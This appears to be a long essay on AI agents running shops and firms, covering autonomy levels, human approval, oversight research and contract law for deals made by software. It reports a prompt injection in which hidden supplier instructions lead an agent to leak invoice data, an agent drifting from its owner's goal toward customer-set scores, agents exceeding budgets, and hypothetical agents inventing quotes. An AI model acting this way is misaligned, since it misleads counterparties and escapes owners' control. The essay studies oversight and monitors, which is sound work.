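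Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in the voice of its AI agent, Luna, says that Luna makes dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and asks "the Board" when a tool breaks or the strategy is unclear. The post responds to someone who had asked for logs showing which decisions humans made and which the AI made. It gives examples, such as orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards, but an agent's own account is weaker evidence than a complete log. In August, Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna had forgotten the policy it wrote and first needed a reminder.

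Bloomberg reported that the shop had lost about $13,000 and that Luna estimated it needed about $500 a day to break even, about half of it for rent. Luna had ordered too many kinds of scented candle and at first scheduled too few staff for the weekend rush. By September, a visitor from the news site SFGate had found no customers. New shops run by people often lose money too, and without a comparable human-run shop, we can't tell how much of the loss Luna caused.

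According to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026), Andon Labs gave another agent, Mona, a café lease in Stockholm, a budget and full operational authority. Fortune says that the café's lead agent advertised for a barista, interviewed candidates by telephone and made offers. Mona also ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account, in which Mona suggested cooking the eggs in the high-speed oven and the staff replied that they would probably explode. Mona also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas caught these mistakes only after Mona had placed the orders. Distill Intelligence, an automated news summary, gives sales of 44,000 kronor, before costs.

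### Which choices the models made

The table shows who made five of the choices in each experiment. "Product" here means choosing from goods that already exist.

| Experiment | Product | Supplier | Price | Order | Recovery from error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench | Model | Model | Model | Model | Model, often unsuccessfully |
| Vending-Bench 2 | Model | Model | Model | Model | Model |
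| Project Vend, phase one | Model, sometimes on a customer's suggestion | Model searched, Andon Labs supplied | Model | Model decided, people carried it out | Model, often after people pointed out the error |
| Seven office machines | Model, with customers' requests | Model | Model | Model proposed, a person bought | Often after people intervened |
| Project Vend, phase two | Model, with customers' requests | Model | Model, partly under an AI boss | Model proposed, a person approved | Often after people intervened |
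| Andon Market | Model | Model | Model | Model | Model, with help from staff and "the Board" |

The price column is the hardest to reconcile with the claim that the AI had no autonomy. A model set prices in every experiment, and in the real shops it quoted prices to customers who could hold it to them. People were most involved in placing orders and recovering from errors. They did enough that the office shops were less autonomous, in the ordinary sense, than "AI-run" suggests.

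None of the models openly replaced profit with a goal of its own. Opus 5 became a wholesaler in the Arena, which Vending Times describes as going beyond its assigned retail operation, but it did so to make money. Sonnet gave up on its goal when it declared the vending business dead. Andon Labs reported in 2025 that it had seen no agent refuse to be shut down.

The happy-hour agent comes closest to changing its goal. After a customer asked it to put a trust score and a business score in every message, it seemed to prioritize raising those scores over profit. The new goal came from the customer, so one could still argue that the agent didn't choose it. But the agent had stopped serving its owner's goal, and nobody with authority over the business had approved the change.

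### Shopkeeping and the $100,000 test

Suleyman's test begins with an original product, and none of these businesses depended on one. Clothius, an agent in the second phase of Project Vend, came closest by designing T-shirts, hats and other goods to customers' specifications. Its most popular item was a stress ball with Anthropic's branding, which takes some design work, but the ball already exists. The colander firm would have to pay for a mould before it sold anything, and if the hinge was too weak, it couldn't recover that money by changing the price.

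The simulated suppliers are also easier to deal with than a factory. Vending-Bench 2 includes dishonest suppliers, but they cheat in ways that somebody programmed. An order of drinks either arrives or doesn't, whereas a factory can deliver 5,000 colanders on time that later warp in the dishwasher. Newer tests cover more kinds of shops but still leave out manufacturing. *AutoVend* (2026) lists simulations of online stores, a cross-border shop and a supermarket, and warns that final results alone reveal little about why an agent succeeded. A high balance could come from shrewd buying or from refusing every refund.

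An average profit can also hide how often a model fails, which matters to an owner with one firm, who gets only one run. In the original Vending-Bench, Gemini 1.5 Flash turned $500 into $571.85 on average. It failed within a few days without selling anything in four of its five runs, and one very good run raised the average.

Opus 5 multiplied its starting money by about 22 in a simulated year. It is misleading to compare this with Suleyman's test, which requires a tenfold increase in a few months, because Opus 5 started with only $500 and one vending machine can sell a limited number of drinks. Andon Labs thinks a strong human strategy could make $63,000, which is still far short of the test's $1 million. Andon Market started with $100,000, as in Suleyman's test, but its founders asked only for a profit, it sells other companies' goods, and it has lost money so far.

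Metatrends claims that the test is "already being passed". Checking this would require bank records, a log of who made each decision and an independent auditor, and no attempt appears to have been checked this way. A small prediction market, *Will AI make a net income of at least $1 mln*, at one point put the chance of a pass at 15%. Its net income requirement is stricter than some versions of the test. A business that grew $100,000 into $1 million would have made only $900,000, and one that sold $1 million of goods might have made no profit.

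## When human approval removes autonomy

One of the office vending agents agreed to sell MacBooks for $5 each, but no order went through because a person had to place it. The third premise of the argument for no autonomy, that a person sets the goal and approves the key points, relies on safeguards like that one.

When a human sets the goal, the system still chooses most of the steps, so the argument that it lacks autonomy depends mainly on the human's approvals. How carefully owners review proposals varies a great deal. An owner might study three proposals over a weekend or approve three hundred without reading them.

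### Five roles for the owner

Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to work without its user. They divide it into five levels, each named after the user's role. To show that the levels don't depend on ability, they imagine an agent that has the same model and the same tools for browsing, running code and writing documents at every level. Each time, the user asks for help understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy since 2022.

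At level 1, the user is an operator, who plans the research with help such as suggested search terms or a report summary. At level 2, the user is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they share the work, but the user can take over the agent's part at any time. At level 3, the user is a consultant. The agent leads and asks for advice, and the user can request changes but may have no way to take over.

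At level 4, the user is an approver. The agent displays its plan but doesn't wait for comments. It contacts the user only when it can't continue alone, such as when it needs a password or a signature for a consequential action. At level 5, the user is an observer who can read the agent's logs and whose only control is an emergency off-switch.

The colander system could also run at any of these levels without a change of model or tools.

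| Level | Owner's role | Choosing the product | After every factory quotes $6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The owner thinks of a colander and asks for a summary of the reviews | The owner decides on thinner walls and asks for new drawings |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both propose products, and the owner edits the list | The owner telephones two factories while the system revises the design |
| 3 | Consultant | The system asks what the owner would like to sell, then develops a colander | The system asks whether thinner walls or a smaller order would be worse |
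| 4 | Approver | The system picks the colander and asks for a yes or no | The system thins the walls, finds a cheaper factory and asks the owner to approve the order |
| 5 | Observer | The system picks the colander | The system thins the walls and places the order |

An approver has less influence than a consultant, even though the agent asks both of them questions. In the research example, a level 3 agent might ask what the user wants from the final report. A level 4 agent picks a format itself, asks for confirmation and offers other formats only if the user says no.

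The owner in the third premise sets the goal and approves the key points. This makes the owner an approver, which puts the system at the second-highest level of autonomy on this scale. To give the system very little autonomy, the owner would have to be an operator and plan the work. The system would then be at the lowest level, which still includes some autonomy.

### Where Suleyman's version belongs

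Suleyman described to 80,000 Hours a version of the product chain in which a person registers the company and manages the bank account. This version fits level 4 best. Those two jobs resemble the obstacles that bring in an approver, because the agent can't complete them without somebody's signature or password. The human approvals in his July 2023 essay also fit the approver role. He doesn't ask the person to suggest products or advise on the bargaining, which would make them a consultant.

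"Manage the bank account" is vague. An owner who decides how much to spend on the mould and how much on advertising is shaping the plan, which is closer to level 3. An owner who registers the company or hands over a company card before the work starts has removed the obstacle, and the system could then run at level 5. Suleyman's version therefore falls below level 5 mostly because of the approvals, which he describes only in passing. His book's forecast that an AI would later pass the test "probably fully autonomously" belongs at level 5.

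The gap between the top two levels can be small in practice. Feng and colleagues observe that some AI companies' safety policies treat the ability to earn money autonomously as a sign of danger. A level 4 agent that needs only a simple approval to start earning carries similar risks to a level 5 agent that earns money alone, even though the level 5 agent may seem riskier under such a policy.

### Autonomy as a design decision

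If autonomy is a design decision separate from capability, as Feng and colleagues argue, the colander firm could switch to a more capable model without giving up any control. But design only partly explains how a system behaves in use. Anthropic describes agents' autonomy in practice as "co-constructed" by the model, the user and the product. An owner can switch off approval prompts that a developer included, and a model can stop to ask a question when nothing requires it to.

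In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave agents email accounts, let them run any command on their own virtual machines and placed no restrictions on their tools. The software could also wake the agents at set times so they could work without a new instruction. Yet the agents, including one told to act autonomously, usually asked their owners for detailed instructions. Faulty timers may explain some of this, but the researchers didn't see the agents become more independent after fixing the setup.

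The agents asked questions often, but not always at the right times. Shapira and colleagues judged that the agents couldn't reliably recognise when a task was beyond them and hand it back to a person. A level 4 agent has a similar problem, because it has to know which actions are serious enough to need approval. If the colander system treats a change in wall thickness as minor, the owner may never get the chance to reject it.

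Feng and colleagues also propose autonomy certificates, which would state the highest level at which an agent may operate with a particular model, set of tools and environment. The developer would submit the agent to an independent body with an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent stays within that level. The body, which could be a government agency, a nonprofit or a company, would also run its own private tests. A new tool or environment would require a renewal, so a colander agent certified for research and email would need a new certificate before it could make payments.

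They suggest finding an agent's level with an "assisted evaluation". A tester sets a target success rate and runs the agent without help. If the agent reaches the target, it counts as level 5. If it doesn't, the tester offers approvals in the next round, then advice, and so on until it reaches the target. The agent's level depends on the least involvement it needed.

This test may confuse autonomy with ability. An agent working without help can fail because it has to wait for permission or because it bargains badly. A person's help could fix either problem, so both kinds of agent could be placed at a lower level of autonomy, although only the wait for permission is a design decision about autonomy. A certificate also describes the agent, not its owner, so it can't show whether the owner reads what they approve. Feng and colleagues leave open how to avoid "meaningless rubber stamping".

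### What makes an approval a real check

For an approval to be a real check, the owner needs to see the options the system rejected, understand them, have time to compare them, and be able to bear the consequences of refusing. If any of these conditions is missing, the approval can become a formality.

An owner who sees only the colander can't tell whether one of the other nine products was better, and an owner who sees only three factories can't judge the 397 that the system ruled out. The owner may also need to know how a request came about. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice data into a file. The agent then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is right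 and the filename looks ordinary, so the request seems fine unless the user knows what is in the file.

Hossain and colleagues tested how much it helps to provide additional information. Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions about an agent's requests, some of which involved procurement and half of which were unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four interfaces.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
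|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Stating the consequence gave a small advantage that could be due to chance, and the researchers call their analysis exploratory. Even with the best interface, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests.

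Information helps only if the owner understands it. An owner who knows nothing about silicone can read that the walls are a millimetre thick without realising they will warp. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, a 2026 study of AI advice in pathology, more experienced professionals relied less on the AI, which could also mean they ignored some good advice. Time pressure made people rely on it more.

Supporting evidence can also make people less critical. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), the accuracy of 46 physicians rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with a language model's help. Physicians who had been right resisted the model's wrong advice 92% of the time when it came without a supporting citation, but only 35% of the time when it had one. A link to a factory's safety certificate could similarly discourage the colander firm's owner from checking the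 factory.

How much the owner loses by refusing depends on when the system asks for approval. The owner can say no with little loss when the system first thinks of the colander. But if the system asks after three weeks of bargaining, just before paying the deposit, refusing could leave the owner with nothing to sell at Christmas. The owner might then approve a contract they would have rejected earlier.

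Letting the owner change a proposal makes it easier to disagree. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Amazon's Bedrock Agents can ask for a simple confirmation or return control to a person, who can edit the details before the action goes ahead. With the second option, an owner could cut the order from 5,000 colanders to 2,000 instead of having to accept the whole order or start again.

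### How people approve in practice

The best data on everyday approvals come from programming. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask users for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the requests are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

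Users were much more critical of whole plans, rejecting 39% of them. Plans involve more questions of taste than single commands do, so the two figures don't measure the same kind of judgement. Still, people seem willing to reject proposals they can assess. The owner of the colander firm might learn more from one plan covering the product, the likely factories and the budget than from fifty requests to send an email.

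Anthropic also reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers doing programming tasks. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Software that automatically reviews each action blocked 89% of the same commands.

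Anthropic published these results to support making its automatic check the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in a test environment, with none of their own projects at risk. An owner with $100,000 at stake would probably be more attentive. But the low stakes don't easily explain why the rejection rate was so much lower after many requests.

When people have to approve so many requests that they stop paying attention, researchers call it approval fatigue. Some users avoid the requests altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to the failure in 105. In 80 reports, users had allowed the agent to act without asking. In 31, the approval request didn't make clear what the command would do. These were all reports of failures, so they don't show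 how often approval prevents one.

Approval may also become less useful over the years. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that long use of AI weakens the skills people need to supervise it. An owner who has let the system find suppliers for two years may no longer know what a reasonable quote looks like. The article is a position paper, and much of the research behind it concerns other kinds of automation. But the colander firm would be especially vulnerable if its owner had never dealt with a factory.

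Anthropic's study of agents in use is more encouraging. New users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approvals in about 20% of sessions, and this rose to more than 40% among users with around 750 sessions. Yet the experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns (the stretches of work between Claude starting and stopping), compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic thinks experienced users move from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

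Other explanations are possible. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks that need more correction, and the original settings required new users to approve each action. Still, the figures are evidence against the idea that people who approve less have stopped supervising. Among Anthropic's own staff, human interventions per session fell from an average of 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

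The agent can also ask for human input. On the most complex tasks, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. About 35% of its stops offered the user a choice between approaches, while 11% asked for approval or confirmation. At these stops, users acted more as consultants than as approvers, although Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

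Watching an AI and interrupting it when necessary suits programming because people can test code before they release it. The owner of the colander firm could interrupt the system while it was designing the hinge, but couldn't take back an offer a factory had already read. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated results, seems to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable. Programmers' habits are therefore only a rough guide to how owners would supervise a purchase.

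A supervisor's confidence is also not a good sign that the supervision works. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of people checking the work of an agent that uses a computer. An interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but it had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

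### Meaningful human control

Approving a system's every action is neither necessary nor sufficient for controlling it. This problem arises in debates about autonomous weapons, where many diplomats and lawyers want people to keep "meaningful human control". Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, argue that having a person in the loop isn't enough. Even someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is in the loop. They propose two conditions a system must meet, called tracking and tracing.

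Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts, and to be able to respond differently if those reasons or facts change. One example of a system that fails this requirement is an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies. It relied on snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

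A supplier search could fail in the same way. Suppose the owner refuses to buy from unsafe factories, and the system looks for factories whose websites display a safety certificate. Its choices might be good for months. But if an inspector found locked fire exits at one factory and the system kept recommending it because the certificate was still online, the system would be tracking certificates instead of safety.

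Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Suppose the colander system's programmer knows it sometimes invents rival quotes but considers this the owner's problem, while the owner accepts responsibility for the firm but believes the system never lies. Neither meets the condition, even if the owner signs every contract.

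These conditions allow a highly autonomous system to be under human control, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think people can and should combine the two. A defender of the third premise might therefore show that the owner controls the colander business without showing that the system lacks autonomy. Similarly, the manager of a purchasing department can be in control and responsible even though the clerks choose the suppliers.

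An owner can be in control and still be dishonest. An owner who wants the system to invent rival quotes, and understands that it will, can meet both conditions. The factory would have good reason to complain, but its complaint would be about how the owner chose to use the system.

### Approving each act or setting limits in advance

Experts on autonomous weapons have disagreed about when people need to exercise control. According to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, Peter Asaro and others want a person to decide on each attack shortly before it happens, while Mark Roorda thinks commanders can keep control by following proper targeting procedures before they deploy the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control doesn't require a person at the moment of action, but they doubt that current procedures ensure that commanders understand the weapon well enough.

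The colander firm's owner has a similar choice, with much less at stake. The owner could approve each action the system takes or set limits beforehand and let it work within them, and these two methods prevent different mistakes.

| Possible mistake | Approval of each act | Limits set in advance |
|---|---|---|
| The system offers $4.30 when the limit is $4.00 | Prevents it if the owner notices | Prevent it if the software enforces them |
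| The contract lets the factory keep the mould | Prevents it if the owner reads and understands the contract | Prevent it only if somebody thought of this term |
| Two factories each accept an order for 5,000 colanders | Prevents it if the second request mentions the first | Prevent it only if they cover the total across all orders |
| The fiftieth request of the day is a bad one | Becomes less reliable as the owner tires | Work as well as they did for the first request |

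Approval works best for problems that nobody predicted, because a person can recognise a bad contract term without having written a rule against it, while limits work best for things that software can measure, such as money and quantities. Limits also still apply when someone deliberately tries to exhaust the owner. For example, a factory could request forty changes to a contract, all trivial except one near the end that costs money. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* mentions work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to cause approval fatigue.

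A limit can also cover a whole sequence of actions. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records where the contents of each file came from and checks every consequential action against the user's original restriction. In the invoice example, the agent was allowed to send the auditor a file, but the monitor could detect that the file contained raw data. In tests, it detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When they let it block actions, the share of cases in which one agent carried out something unsafe fell from 43.3% to 5.0%, and the agent completed slightly fewer harmless tasks. A similar monitor could add up all the colander system's orders before letting it place another.

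Limits take work to set up and maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a sandbox, a closed environment that prevents an agent from taking dangerous actions. The sandbox is safe, but somebody has to configure it for each new capability. If the colander firm restricts payments to a list of known suppliers, the system can't pay a new factory until the owner adds it to the list. Without such a rule, the system could pay anyone, including a fraudster, as long as the payment was within budget.

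Anthropic argues that regulators shouldn't require people to approve every action, because this would slow the work without necessarily making it safer. It would rather regulators focus on whether people are in a position to monitor an agent and intervene. Anthropic sells agents and benefits from fewer interruptions, but the evidence on approval fatigue supports its argument. That evidence doesn't support removing every approval, since users who rejected 39% of plans were evidently still making choices.

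The colander firm could cap the total budget and the order size, restrict the system to approved suppliers, and have the owner review only the product, the contract and the deposit. For each of these three decisions, the system would show the options it had rejected and ask early enough for the owner to say no. The owner would then have a good chance of stopping a bad deal, but the system would still be at level 4 because it would choose the options, write to the factories and bargain over the price between approvals.

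## Who is bound and who is liable when software makes a deal

Suppose the colander system emails a factory to accept a price of $4.60 each for 5,000 colanders, although the owner's limit is $4.00. The programmer's check on the limit covers purchase orders but not emails. The order comes to $23,000, which is $3,000 more than the owner allowed and $2,000 more than the colanders are worth to the firm at $4.20 each.

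Contract law usually binds a firm to the deals its software makes, even when nobody reviewed them, because it treats the software as the firm's instrument. The firm usually can't escape a deal with a factory by arguing that software is only a tool and can't agree to anything, or that the system acted by itself, against instructions.

### Contracts that nobody reviewed

Courts faced this problem long before language models. The Singapore Court of Appeal cited two English examples in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), a case about cryptocurrency trades. In a 1971 case about a car park, Lord Denning reasoned that the owner of a ticket machine makes an offer by presenting it as ready to take money, and that a customer accepts by paying. In 2007, the English High Court considered software that issued insurance policies on criteria the insurers had set. Those policies bound an insurer even if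 it did not yet know about them.

In the United States, the main statute is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model text for states to enact. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*, an analysis of AI shopping agents, says that 49 of the 50 states have adopted it. *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, a guide by the law firm Proskauer, identifies New York as the exception and says that a federal statute on electronic signatures also applies.

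The act calls such software an "electronic agent". The term covers any program that someone uses "independently to initiate an action" or to respond to electronic records, wholly or partly "without review or action by an individual". The colander agent fits this definition, and so does a simple workflow without AI that reorders stock overnight.

The Massachusetts General Court's *Automated transactions; contracts*, the act's rule on forming contracts, lets two electronic agents form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions or the terms. An electronic agent can also form one with a person, which covers an AI that bargains with a factory's sales manager.

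This rule removes only the objection that no human looked at the deal. According to notes from the Alaska Legislature, the act is not a general contracting statute and does not change the ordinary rules of contract. Under Ohio's version, which Trellis' *Automated transaction* reproduces, other law likewise determines the terms of an automated contract. A court would still have to decide whether the email was an acceptance and whether a mistake undoes it.

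### Attributing the deal to a person

In July 2024, the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which has legal force only where a country enacts it. The Model Law, published with an explanatory guide (UNCITRAL, 2025), defines an automated system as one that can act "without the necessary review or intervention of a natural person". Because of the word "necessary", a system meets the definition even if someone supervises it, so the owner's approval points would not take the colander system outside this law.

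Under the Model Law, the parties can agree on a procedure for deciding whose act the software's output is. Otherwise, the output is treated as the act of whoever uses the system to produce it. To identify that person, a court can consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefits from the action. All three point to the colander firm, which deployed the system, set the price limit and would receive the colanders. The company that hosts the language model doesn't become the buyer, though the firm may have a claim against that company if the service was faulty.

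A surprising result is not enough to break this link between the output and the user. But an optional article deals with surprises separately. It prevents the other party from relying on the software's action if two conditions hold:

1. The user could not reasonably have expected the action.
2. The other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

The colander firm may find the first condition harder to meet than it looks. Some models in Zhu and colleagues' bargaining experiments exceeded their budgets, so a factory's lawyer could argue that a careful buyer would expect occasional overspending. The second condition protects a factory that had no reason to suspect a problem.

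The parties can override both the attribution rule and the optional article by agreement, so a firm can settle these matters before its software starts bargaining. The European Law Institute adopted model rules on digital assistants for consumers in 2025 and is now working on terms for businesses. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) presents a working draft from May that the institute has not yet approved.

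### Why an AI agent is not an agent in law

In the law of agency, an agent acts for someone else, the principal, and can change the principal's legal position. The agent must be a legal person, meaning a human, company or other entity that can hold rights and owe duties. An agent agrees to act, owes the principal loyalty and obedience, and may have to pay for breaking those duties. Software can't do any of this, so an "electronic agent" isn't an agent in this sense. UNCITRAL's guide describes automated systems as tools with no legal personality.

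The difference matters when someone exceeds a mandate. Suppose the firm's purchasing clerk had accepted $4.60 after her employer told her to stop at $4.00. She would have had no actual authority to pay that much, but the deal would still bind the firm if the firm's own conduct had led the factory to reasonably believe she could agree to that price. Lawyers call this apparent authority. Without it, the firm could refuse the deal or adopt it.

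With the AI, there is no agent whose authority the factory needs to check. The $4.00 limit is an instruction the firm gave to its own equipment, so the firm can't get out of the deal by saying the equipment lacked permission. The results are usually similar to those under the rule for clerks, though this rule sounds harsher on the firm. Whether a clerk or an AI makes the deal, a limit the factory couldn't have known about doesn't protect the firm. If the factory knew the AI was not supposed to go above $4.00, the firm can rely on the rules about mistakes or unexpected actions instead of the rules about authority.

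The larger difference is in how the firm can recover its loss. In principle, it might recover some from a clerk who disobeyed, but an AI has no money and nobody can sue it, so the firm would have to seek compensation from the programmer or the software supplier.

Agency law still applies to the people around the system. If an intern connected the AI to the company's email without permission, the factory might have to show that the intern had authority to use the AI for the company. The buyer is the company, not its owner personally. Suleyman left the job of registering the company to a human, and registration creates the legal person that owes the factory money.

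### A cryptocurrency trade at 250 times the market rate

While drafting the Model Law, UNCITRAL considered a rule for determining what a party knew or intended when its software acted alone, but decided to leave the question to judges. Singapore's courts had already faced it in *Quoine*.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and supplied most of its buy and sell orders through a program that copied prices from other exchanges. On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update this program, which lost access to outside prices. The number of available orders gradually fell. The exchange's software then calculated that some customers who had borrowed money to trade might be unable to repay it, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price on offer.

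The best price came from B2C2, another trading firm. Its director, Maxime Boonen, had programmed a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether so that his software would always have a price to use. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin. In 13 trades on 19 April, B2C2 sold around 309 ether for about 3,093 bitcoin. At the market rate, it would have received about 12 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

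Quoine argued that the buyers had made a mistake that B2C2 could not fairly exploit. In Singapore, one party's mistake can undo a contract under the common law or under equity, a more flexible body of rules. Under the common law, the mistake must concern a fundamental term and the other party must actually have known of it. Under equity, it may be enough that the other party should have known of the mistake, but that party must also have acted unconscionably.

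Four of the five judges rejected the argument. Both programs had worked as their programmers intended, so the buyers had wrongly assumed that the exchange wouldn't fail, but they weren't mistaken about the terms of the trade. The majority also considered whether B2C2 had known of a mistake. No one at B2C2 was involved in the trades as they happened, so the majority looked at what Boonen knew when he wrote the program, and at anything he or the people running it learned before the trades. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone acting by mistake would ever accept his fallback price, and whether he meant to exploit that. He had chosen the price mainly to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened, so the trades stood.

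Jonathan Mance dissented. He thought the test should be what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. The morning after the trades, Boonen emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". The majority gave the email little weight because he sent it after the trades. Mance thought it showed that the error was obvious and that B2C2 shouldn't keep the windfall. He called computers "outworkers, not overlords", meaning that people who use them don't submit unconditionally to whatever they do.

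### When no programmer foresaw the offer

The majority's test suits a program like B2C2's, because Boonen chose the price himself. It is harder to apply when a language model composes the offers, because none of the people involved thought of the $4.60 figure. The staff of the AI company that trained the model have never heard of the colander firm, the firm's programmer wrote a loop and some tools, and the owner wrote a goal and a limit.

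In the $4.60 case, this is less of a problem than it seems, because the legal test for mistake is what the *other* side knew. The factory's sales manager is a person, so a court can examine her emails and question her in the ordinary way.

The majority's test may not protect the firm if the factory also uses an AI. Suppose the colander agent misplaces a decimal point and offers $36.00 instead of $3.60. The factory's agent, which has instructions to get a good price, accepts within a second. The bill is $180,000, more than the firm's entire budget. Nobody at the factory planned to exploit typing errors or saw the offer before the deal, so the factory probably lacked the knowledge the test requires, and the firm would owe the money. Under Mance's test, the firm could avoid paying, because anyone in the trade who saw that price for a silicone colander would recognise a mistake.

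The majority answered the objection that programmers can't see into the future by requiring Boonen to have foreseen only the type of mistake, not the exact one. A court could extend this by asking whether the factory should have expected its agent to accept absurdly generous offers. But the majority also asked whether the programmer was acting to take advantage of such mistakes, which is different from failing to guard against them.

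Mance's approach also has drawbacks. If the factory has already bought silicone for the order, undoing the deal hurts it for having relied on the contract, and his case for relief depended partly on B2C2 having suffered no such harm. The majority worried about certainty, and reasoned that traders who choose to let software make contracts have given up the chance to check the terms one last time.

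A later court could decline to apply the majority's test to AI. The majority limited it to deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input, and the trial judge expected the law to develop for computers that might have "a mind of [their] own". But determinism may be the wrong criterion. Boonen's knowledge was useful as evidence because he had chosen the number. A developer can set a language model to give nearly the same reply each time and still have no idea what that reply will be until the model writes it.

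A more radical objection is that such deals may not be contracts at all. *Agentic commerce*, an article by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, quotes the scholar L. H. Scholz, who argues that vague instructions to an algorithm do not show enough intention to support a contractual promise. This objection is serious when an owner says "do something worthwhile with $100,000". It is weaker in the $4.60 case, where the instruction about price was exact and the system broke it. The factory also never saw the instructions, only an email from a firm that had sent software to negotiate, and courts generally judge agreement by what each side communicated.

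### Air Canada and its chatbot's words

A firm can be liable for information its software gives even when the software has made no deal. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt was booking a flight after his grandmother's death and asked Air Canada's chatbot about fares. The chatbot gave him a wrong answer, and in 2024 British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay him $650.88 in damages, according to *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* (Thompson, 2024).

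Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean, "in effect", that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions, and called the argument remarkable. In a passage that Low (2024) quotes, the tribunal treated the chatbot as just another part of the airline's website.

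Moffatt won because the airline was negligent, not because the chatbot had made a contract on the airline's terms. According to a summary by the law firm Lerners, he had to establish that the airline owed him a duty of care, that the chatbot's statement was untrue or misleading, that the airline was negligent in making it, and that he lost money by relying on it. Thorough testing might therefore protect a firm from liability for a chatbot's rare false statement, but it doesn't excuse the firm from paying for what its negotiator agreed to buy, as in the $4.60 case.

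The colander agent could create this kind of liability by falsely telling a factory that a national retailer has already ordered 50,000 colanders. If the factory turned away other work as a result, it might claim its loss from the firm. The factory might find it harder to win than Moffatt did, since a court may expect a business to check a buyer's statements more carefully than a passenger checks an airline's website.

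*Moffatt* is also a weak precedent. The law professor Hedley (2024) told colleagues in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* that the decision was low-level and its analysis rather superficial, though he expected many similar cases.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

A California statute bars a version of the airline's supposed argument. Under Assembly Bill 316, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly harmed someone may not argue in their defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (*Civil Code section 1714.46*). The governor signed the bill in October 2025 (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*, 2025). The law firm Baker Botts says it took effect on 1 January 2026 and calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

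The law doesn't make AI companies or their customers liable for everything their systems do. A defendant can still use evidence that the AI didn't cause the harm or that nobody could have foreseen it. A defendant can also point to the fault of others, according to a machine-written summary in the AGORA database that is awaiting review.

Suppose the agent advertises its thinned colander as dishwasher-safe, but a customer's colander warps in the dishwasher and later gives way, scalding the customer. In California, the firm couldn't defend itself by saying that the AI wrote the advertisement on its own initiative. It could argue that the customer had melted the colander on a stove, or try to argue that nobody could have foreseen that the agent would fail to account for its own design change.

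That last argument comes close to the banned one because it uses the same facts, but the firm has to prove something different. It has to show that a reasonable business would not have anticipated the problem; showing that no person chose the wording isn't enough. This is difficult because agents are well known to carry errors from one step to the next.

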